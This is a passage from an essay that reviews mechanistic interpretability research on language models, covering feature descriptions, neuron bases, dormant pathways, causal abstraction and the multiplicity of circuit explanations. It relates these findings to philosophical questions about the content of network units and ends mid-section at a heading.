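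Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens reads single tokens, whereas many concepts take several. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readings were noisy, and later ones were close to the model's output. Because J is an average, the lens can misdescribe a unit whose effect depends on context. If a unit promotes "France" after a preposition and suppresses it after "France and", the two effects partly cancel. Some units may have no characteristic words, such as one that makes later layers copy from earlier in the text.

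Averaging J over all distances between t and t′ also hides how far ahead the French unit has its effect. If the unit raises "France" at the next position and nothing later, it looks like a forecast, but if it raises "French" and "euro" thirty words later, it looks more like a record of where the story takes place. Researchers could separate these cases by calculating J for each distance.

### Input and output descriptions of the same latent

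In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) described units by their effects and compared these descriptions with the usual ones. To find the effects, they either multiplied a unit's direction by W_U, as in the logit lens, or amplified the unit and recorded which tokens' scores changed most, a method called Token Change. A language model then turned the list of tokens into a description.

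Researchers tested whether each description predicted the texts that activate the unit and whether it predicted the unit's effect on generated text. Descriptions based on outputs captured the effects better than descriptions based on activating texts, and combining the two did best on both tests. Output descriptions also helped the researchers find inputs that activate some "dead" units, which had never fired on the text searched before. For example, if a unit promotes words about sailing, texts about sailing are a sensible place to look for inputs that activate it.

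A description that combines causes and effects can still leave unclear how they are related. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a latent that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, promotes "cute" and "lovely". Describing it as "cats" omits its effect, "affectionate words" omits what activates it, and "cats and affectionate words" suggests that it responds to both. They therefore ask for three descriptions, covering the inputs, the outputs, and how the two are connected. They call the third "functional", and here it would be that the latent responds to cats by making affectionate language more likely.

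DAFI is a language model agent that chooses its own next experiment. It guesses all three descriptions, tests them, and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. To test the input description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that shouldn't. Random text lacks these near misses. The output score is the share of the total increase in token scores that the description covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that the latent suppresses. Suppose amplifying the cat latent raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated word by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. "Affectionate words" then scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. Both would pass the threshold of 0.5.

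On 100 latents from the small model Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7% on average, compared with 27.8% for those from Token Change. Among latents for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, the two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. The French unit is probably more typical in this respect than the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

This figure means that we can't infer a latent's effects from its input label. It doesn't mean that 70.7% of input labels are wrong. A language model predicts what comes next, and the word after "cat" is seldom "cat", so a useful latent will often promote something other than what activates it.

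The functional descriptions are harder to check than the other two. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each description connects the evidence from both sides, but a fluent writer can connect almost any two things. Liu and colleagues had two interpretability researchers rate 40 of the descriptions without seeing the scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's. This shows that people and the model find the same connections convincing, but showing that a connection is real would require using it to predict something new, such as what the latent promotes on a kind of text the agent hasn't tried.

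### The "John" neuron

A unit can also look simpler when described by its outputs than by its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributes to the model's answer when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, since password software has nothing to do with the New Testament. Its automatic description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention John. But in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream.

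Shone and Dunlap explain in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so it can't add one thing for software and another for scripture. In Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two signals, one of which works as a gate, so the activation can be positive or negative. When the gate is open, the "John" neuron has only negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its vector.

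Shone and Dunlap re-examined three reasons why researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons: they fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds, then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

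The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds at one moment, so neurons can still fire on many unrelated topics. Part of the unity comes from the architecture, because a neuron with one output vector always adds the same thing, apart from strength and sign. In the study, this vector usually read as one concept rather than a mixture. The J-lens might make vectors look more unified than they are, since it describes them by single tokens. A single token can cover several concepts, so a neuron that promoted "bank" would look unified whether the text was about rivers or money.

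On an effects theory, the neuron's content is something like "the next word is John", and activating in different contexts doesn't make the neuron polysemantic. A causal theorist has to list the situations that activate it, and the list may be long. But "contexts in which the name John is due" would cover both prompts and might be short enough to count as one content. The input description may have failed because its writer looked for a shared topic and didn't consider the word that came next.

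In practice, it is useful to know both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Detection depends on what activates a neuron, while steering depends on what it contributes, so someone who only wants to steer could work from the output description alone.

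### Tracing a neuron through its circuits

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence with a neuron's place in the network. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few experts. The paper describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be poor units. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to so many kinds of input that no short description fits, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly they fire.

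Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero in each forward pass, which Goodfire reported raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the extremes of its range, above the 97th percentile when positive and below the 3rd when negative, so they concentrated on these strong activations.

Next they asked what a neuron was doing each time it fired strongly. For a given text, they traced a small circuit made up of the neuron, the earlier neurons that had driven it and the later neurons that used its output. Then they grouped similar circuits into "modes". Whether two texts belong to the same mode depends on whether the neuron has the same neighbours in both, however similar or different the texts are. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with much larger effects than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a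 rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but where a neuron had several modes, there were few enough to describe.

This is close to a role theory of content, because a neuron's connections determine which of its firings count as the same. It also gives a principled way to settle some arguments about whether a unit has one content or two. For the French unit, we would check whether the same later neurons use its signal after "Paris" in a travel guide and in a political speech. The answer still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, and somebody has to choose that threshold.

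Finally, an agent ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways. In detection, the judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. In simulation, rather than relying on correlation alone, the team replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation would recover 0.08, the descriptions would recover about 0.058. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

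The simulation result seems to me the most informative of the three. A correlation treats all activations alike, whereas this test weights each error by how much it matters to the network's predictions, but it applies only to the high-activation range. Detection against random text is much easier, for the same reason that "stop" could pass for "don't stop". Writing new texts shows that a description names something that reliably makes the neuron fire, but it favours narrow descriptions, as other tests on generated text do. testingthewaters also suggests checking, as a simple baseline, whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt.

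### Do weak activations belong to the content?

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures came from one model. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

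| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Their 7.8% excludes the neurons in their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, and needed 12% when the neurons to keep were chosen from all of them.

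They also raised a doubt about selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons in an expert seemed to respond to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and they expect that it may behave differently. If the result held for that model too, a description such as "fires on chemical names" might be true of a neuron only because its router sends it mostly scientific text. A causal theorist could treat the router's choice as part of the neuron's normal conditions, but the description would no longer hold if someone moved the neuron elsewhere.

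The reply weakens the claim that large models are simple, because explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model may require considering 286,000 neurons. It is less of a problem for the claim that each neuron's strong firings have a short description. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports the focus on strong firings by comparing neurons with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' latents, many of which tracked single neurons. This focus is harder to justify in image classifiers, where a neuron's highest activations can account for only a very small part of its causal effect and weaker activations often come from quite different inputs.

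Should a feature's description cover its weak firings? In Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines.

A neuron's firing strength scales the vector it adds without changing the direction, so a weak firing on "steam engine" pushes the output the same way as a strong one on "Titanic", only less. To apply the use criterion, researchers could ablate only the weak firings and check whether predictions on texts about steam engines get worse. If they do, the network relies on the wider pattern, and "the Titanic" is too narrow a description. If they don't, the weak firings are probably noise that did too little harm for training to remove. The same test would show whether weak firings on "Normandy" make the French unit a unit for places in France. But 2.9% is an average over all texts, and the loss could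 be large on a few rare ones where weak signals matter.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In a small example like theirs, a layer has three neurons, A, B and C. A and C have an activation of 1 on a French city and 0 on any other city. B is always 0. The later layers ignore A and calculate the score for "France" as 2 × B + C, so in ordinary use only C changes the score.

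The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives A and B equal weight. Its value is 0.71 on "Lyon" and 0 on "Turin" because A differs between them. Swapping the Lyon value into the Turin run moves the activations along this direction from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The score for "France" becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as for "Lyon". The swap has this effect because it turns the information in A, which nothing in the network uses, into activity in B, which had been dormant. So the result doesn't show that the network stores "French city" along this direction, though it seems to.

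Ablating the neurons one at a time would expose the mistake, because only removing C changes the score. Checking B's activation would also expose it, because B never has a value of 0.5 on ordinary text. Ablating the direction wouldn't expose it, because that would change the Lyon activations from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lower the score from 1 to 0.

The problem matters in practice for methods such as distributed alignment search, which look for the direction whose swap has the largest effect and so may select one like this. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must identify which of two people received something. Much of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers couldn't read. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed their checks, so the checks don't reject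 every swap.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check may reject good explanations along with bad ones. If a network spreads one variable over several neurons, the variable's direction can easily have one part that affects later layers and another that doesn't. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

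Both sides can accept the arithmetic of the three-neuron example, but they disagree about how often real cases resemble it and whether splitting a direction into parts is a fair way to tell. A claim about content that relies on a successful swap should therefore include evidence that the pathway is active when nobody intervenes. That evidence again depends on the choice of texts. If B fired on French cities in Italian text, it would no longer count as dormant, and there would be more reason to think that the direction through A and B represents French cities.

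## When several readings of one circuit pass every test

Interpreting a whole circuit at once can leave the content of its units open, just as interpreting one unit alone did with the French unit. In networks small enough for researchers to check a very large share of the possible readings, thousands of conflicting readings passed the usual tests. We might expect a whole circuit to rule out more wrong readings, because if we misread one unit, the units that use its signal should stop making sense. Researchers have more recently tested this idea on language models.

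### Matching a circuit to an algorithm

To interpret a whole circuit, researchers propose a simple algorithm and a mapping from the circuit's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. For the French unit, the mapping might set the variable "French city mentioned" to "yes" when the activation is above 2 and to "no" otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind this method in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that we already know every low-level cause of a network's behaviour, because we can write down all its weights and activations, but that nobody can follow an explanation in those terms. Their theory is meant to distinguish an algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network from a "just-so" story.

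Circuit error measures whether a circuit accounts for the network's behaviour. Researchers run the circuit without the rest of the network and count how often its answer differs:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) · Σ match(S(x), N(x))

The sum runs over all n inputs x. S(x) is the circuit's answer, N(x) is the whole network's answer, and "match" is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The error is 0 when the circuit gives the same answer as the network on every input.

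The consistency condition concerns the reading of the circuit's units. It requires that

τ(F(u)) = f(τ(u))

where u is the activations at one stage, F is the network's next step, f is the algorithm's next step, and τ is the mapping. We can run the network for a step and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the algorithm for a step. A mapping is consistent if both routes give the same value at every step.

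Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, uses the swaps described earlier. Researchers run the network on a base input b but give a unit the activation it has on a source input s. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and check whether the answers agree:

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ match(N(b; unit from s), A(b; variable from s))

Here A is the algorithm, and the sum runs over all pairs of b and s. An accuracy of 1 means every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

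Researchers can find a circuit and then look for a reading of its units, relying on circuit error and consistency, or they can choose an algorithm and then search the network for units that could carry its variables, relying on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Distributed alignment search takes the second approach.

### Two algorithms in one network

A small invented network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. Its four hidden units are h = A + B, g = max(0, A + B − 1), k = max(0, A − B) and m = max(0, B − A).

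| A | B | h | g | k | m | h − 2g | k + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both h − 2g and k + m equal XOR on every input. The network averages them, and we read any output above 0.25 as 1 and anything else as 0. If we remove either pair of units, h and g or k and m, the output on (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.5, which still counts as 1. Each pair is therefore a perfect circuit.

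The two circuits use different algorithms. In the first, h is on if at least one input is 1, g is on if both are, and the answer is "h but not g". In the second, k is on if only A is 1, m is on if only B is 1, and the answer is "k or m". Only the first has a step that checks whether both inputs are 1. Ablation wouldn't help us choose between them, because removing either pair changes no answers. A careless researcher might even conclude that neither pair matters.

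The tests do exclude some readings. Suppose we read h as AND, counting it as on only when it is 2. This works for the step from the inputs to h, because h is 2 exactly when A and B are both 1. But g is also on only when both inputs are 1, so h and g are both off for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). The circuit outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and no rule can give both outputs from "off, off", so the reading fails the consistency condition at the output.

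Reading h as "at least one" passes, but the four ordinary inputs don't determine the rule for the final step. Since h is never off while g is on, the rule could be "h but not g" or "exactly one of h and g". Suppose we swap in a value for g, running the circuit on (0, 0) but giving g the value it has on (1, 1). The output is (0 − 2)/2 = −1, which counts as 0. That matches "h but not g" and rules out "exactly one", which predicts 1. A similar swap shows that the other circuit's final rule is "k or m", not "exactly one of k and m". So four readings of these two circuits fit the ordinary inputs, and only two also pass the swaps. Both of these readings have an IIA of 1 as long as we run each circuit alone.

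Both algorithms mispredict some swaps in the intact network. If we run the network on (0, 1) and give h its value from (0, 0), the algorithm for h and g predicts 0, but m still contributes 0.5 and the answer stays 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swaps of h match its algorithm 14 times, and swaps of k or m match theirs 13 times. No combination of the algorithms that treats h simply as "at least one" predicts every swap, because with g and m on and k off, the answer is 0 if h is 1 and 1 if h is 2. We would have to treat h as the number of inputs that are 1, which would more or less copy the network's own arithmetic.

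### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in trained networks. One network, which had learned XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 perfect ones. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent on XOR data. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, with at least one for each algorithm, not counting mappings that were only narrower versions of others.

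These totals count a circuit with one extra connection as a new circuit, so 85 perfect circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms. In the invented network, for example, h, g and k together also form a perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues had already left out readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1, and they consider most of the remaining explanations incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour in the same terms but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

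As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts didn't single one out. Longer training reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

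Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations, which had risen with network size, fell significantly up to four gates and didn't change significantly after that. They had expected a fall, because a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to infer from these results whether their circuits have more explanations or fewer. In a network somewhat larger than the logic-gate ones, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

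### What the rival readings have in common

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 consistent readings of one circuit. In half of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer means "not both inputs" and its neighbour means "neither input". In the other half, the meanings are swapped. The readings disagree because each allows a neuron only two values, and they put the cut-off between those values in different places. The first neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A cut-off of −0.003 separates "both" from the other cases, and one of 0.321 separates "neither" from the rest. The neuron therefore carries both distinctions, as h does in the invented network, and "how many inputs are 1" would describe it without forcing a choice between them. Whether the later layers use both distinctions is a separate question.

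Swaps narrow the choice considerably. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and only four had a perfect mapping. Those four have 12 mappings between them, and in all 12, the same neuron registers whether both inputs are 1. The mappings differ in which of the other two first-layer neurons registers "at least one", and in what happens in the next layer. Explanations can therefore describe different algorithms and still assign the same content to some of the neurons.

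### Mappings without limits

The mappings so far have been simple, with a cut-off dividing a neuron's activations into two ranges. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that mappings of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that solves the same task, under four assumptions. It must be possible to list all the inputs, as it is with texts. No layer may lose information about the input. For each possible answer, every layer must have some activations that would produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

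The proof works because the mapping can do much of the computation. If no layer loses information, every text produces a distinct pattern of activations. A complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table that converts this pattern to the value of the algorithm's variable. After the value is swapped, the mapping can convert the new value to whatever activations make the later layers give the required answer. The network then gets a perfect score even if it doesn't compute the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

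Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. Their main test on language models was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear mappings, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear mappings, which just rotate the activation space, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

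Claims about where a network stores a variable also depended on the mapping. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results are no longer there in a usable form. The difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

The non-linear mappings for indirect object identification did fail one test, in which their accuracy was low on sentences containing names that hadn't occurred in the sentences used to fit them. A mapping that works only for familiar names has probably memorised something about those names, so testing on new names is much more informative. Allowing only linear mappings also helps, but researchers who do this assume that the network stores its variables along directions. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think it does, at least in this case, but admit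 they can't justify this formally. Their result also makes it harder to interpret the recent success of non-linear methods at locating variables in language models.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for more than one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time with all other connections switched off. They shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share. When the team collected 20 circuits, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20.

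Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for this task, all active in normal operation. They argue that we should expect this, because a large model contains so many possible circuits that some very different ones are bound to produce nearly the same output. But if such circuits are bound to exist, finding one is weak evidence that training built it as a separate mechanism.

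Some of Chen and colleagues' own figures support this. When they removed either of the two circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. In the invented XOR network, by contrast, each pair of units works perfectly when we remove the other. The few connections that the GPT-2 circuits share seem to be very important. The 11 that appeared in all 20 circuits were enough alone for over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues identified three of these as a core, and removing any two of the three from the intact model reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

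They argue against an essential core by pointing out that removing any one of the three connections made almost no difference. They also found good circuits that lacked all three when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. This second result is less convincing than it sounds, because if the names always come in the same order, the right answer is always in the same place. A circuit could then succeed by copying the first name, for example, without registering who gave the mango to whom.

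In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether different circuits mean different computations. In their task, a model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They divided words into four bands from rare to common, added a mixed condition, and searched for circuits separately in each, finding 75 circuits across five Pythia models. The average overlap between circuits for different bands ranged from 76% of their connections in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. Taken alone, the lower overlap would suggest that the larger models process rare and common words differently.

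But the circuits were interchangeable. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words worked as well as swapping them within a band. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits, and in the largest model three searches agreed on only about a quarter of the connections. Makou and colleagues got broadly similar results for a grammatical task, choosing between "is" and "are".

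A control experiment makes their conclusion more persuasive. They trained small models on a task in which the first token determines whether the right answer is a word from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The search then found circuits that overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So these methods can detect different mechanisms where they exist. However, Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, and two circuits could use the same connection to carry different features. Their result therefore doesn't show that every unit inside a component has the same content in both circuits.

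They also found that a common way of scoring circuits inflates their scores. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any one of them. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. The test restores connections that an incomplete circuit lacks, so the circuit can look almost perfect.

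### Groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a simpler kind of claim, that a particular group of neurons is responsible for an answer. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, and put them to three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character?" (Simba). This changed the final answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

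A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group affected in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were much more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. When a model is close to switching answers, many different small changes are enough to switch it, and the neurons that produce them needn't be separate representations of Simba.

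Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass a causal test without having the content we would expect. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they represented the correct capital or any other particular city.

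### Is there a fact about which reading is right?

When several explanations of a circuit pass every test, the content may be indeterminate, the tests may be too weak, or the network may do several things. The evidence supports different answers in different cases.

A network does several things if each circuit is active on ordinary inputs and still works when we disable the others. The invented XOR network meets this condition by design, and its two algorithms are both correct because they describe different units. The two GPT-2 circuits don't meet it, at least on the published figures. Makou and colleagues say the variation among their own circuits could come from an unstable search, from a single mechanism that researchers can trim in several ways, or from several mechanisms in the model. They note that only removing several circuits in a targeted way would be specific evidence of several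 mechanisms.

Weak tests probably account for more of the surplus. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed when they are so flexible that many fit the data, as Sutter and colleagues' mappings are, and using more targeted interventions when a network has several pathways that are each sufficient. It also recommends running the same method on a network with random weights, because finding an equally good explanation there would make the result weak evidence about the trained network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. In the XOR network, neither algorithm alone would meet this requirement, because each covers only half of the network.

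Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic answer of accepting several explanations if each helps us predict and control the network. This may be good enough for research, but it is harder to accept in an audit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures the drawbacks of having several defensible explanations in that setting. Some multiplicity is harmless, however. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit can have a different interpretation at each level of abstraction, and argues that we have to accept this if we want to compare interpretations at all. For example, "A differs from B" and the more detailed "at least one but not both" are both true descriptions of what the circuit made of h and g computes.

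Stricter tests would still not settle every question about content, because circuit error, consistency and IIA compare the values of variables, not their names. If we rename "French city" as "France is coming" and keep the same cut-off, every swap has the same result, so the score stays the same. This hardly matters in the XOR networks, where knowing that g is on only for (1, 1) tells us nearly everything about what it represents. But in a language model, a variable's name usually implies much more than its values on the tested inputs. So even if a circuit were identifiable, with only one algorithm and one mapping passing every test, interpreters could still disagree about the content of its units.

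That remaining disagreement is the closest to Quine's rival translations. The 24 readings of the XOR circuit also resemble them, because changing one neuron's meaning from "not both" to "neither" requires changing its neighbour's meaning and at least one later gate, much as Quine's linguist can keep an odd translation of "gavagai" by adjusting other translations. But most rival explanations of circuits fit only the tests that researchers happened to run, whereas Quine's rival translations fit everything the speakers would ever say.

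Méloux and colleagues compare their findings to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. This comparison is also too strong, because competing readings of a circuit can predict different results. In the XOR network, the algorithm for h and g predicts that some swaps of h will change the answer, whereas the algorithm for k and m doesn't include h and predicts that none will. An interpretability researcher can test such predictions by changing any activation in the network and observing the output, but Quine's linguist can't make the equivalent change to the state behind a single word in a speaker's head.

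## What agreement between interpreters shows

When tests support more than one reading of a unit, researchers often ask whether interpreters agree. Even if agreement doesn't fix a unit's content, it can be evidence of it. That evidence is weaker the more likely the interpreters were to agree anyway, and weaker if they could all have made the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable. Both say yes to 85 and both say no to 5. They split on the other 10, with each rater alone in saying yes to five of them. Their raw agreement is 0.90, which sounds high. But each rater says yes to 90 features. If they had picked those 90 at random, both would have said yes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both no 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82% of features by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

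κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If the same raters had both said yes to 45 features and both no to 45, and split evenly on 10, their raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa is lower in the actual sample because nearly everything in it looked interpretable to the raters, not because they were careless. They had few chances to show that they would reject the same features. Of the 15 features that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5.

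For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which larger disagreements count for more. With quadratic weights, a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. Two raters who often differ by one point can therefore have a high weighted kappa.

### Agreeing that a description is plausible

The two researchers who rated 40 functional descriptions for Liu and colleagues worked independently. Weighted kappa for their plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.841. They also sorted the 40 latents into three groups: "equivalent" if the inputs and outputs have the same meaning, "shift" if the meanings differ but are connected, and "break" if no connection is supported. They agreed on 28 of the 40, and kappa was only 0.576.

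Part of the gap comes from the weighting, because the kappa for the three groups was unweighted. But most of the gap remains if we count a plausibility rating of 4 or 5 as a pass and anything lower as a fail, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.826. The two researchers also used the three labels in different proportions. If they had used them in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least a third, and 70% raw agreement would have given a kappa of at most 0.55, which is lower than the actual figure. Some of their disagreement was therefore probably about where one category ends and the next begins.

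The lower kappa seems to me more relevant to questions about content. To rate plausibility, the researchers only had to decide whether an existing description was acceptable. Two people could both give a 5 to "French city" and to "the word France is coming", so their perfect agreement wouldn't favour either description. The three groups exclude one another, so the researchers had to choose one. Liu and colleagues' finding that inputs and outputs differ in meaning for 70.7% of latents uses the same three groups. A language model assigned the latents to these groups, with some review by the team. We should probably treat the percentage as approximate.

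### A match of 97.3% and a correlation of 0.74

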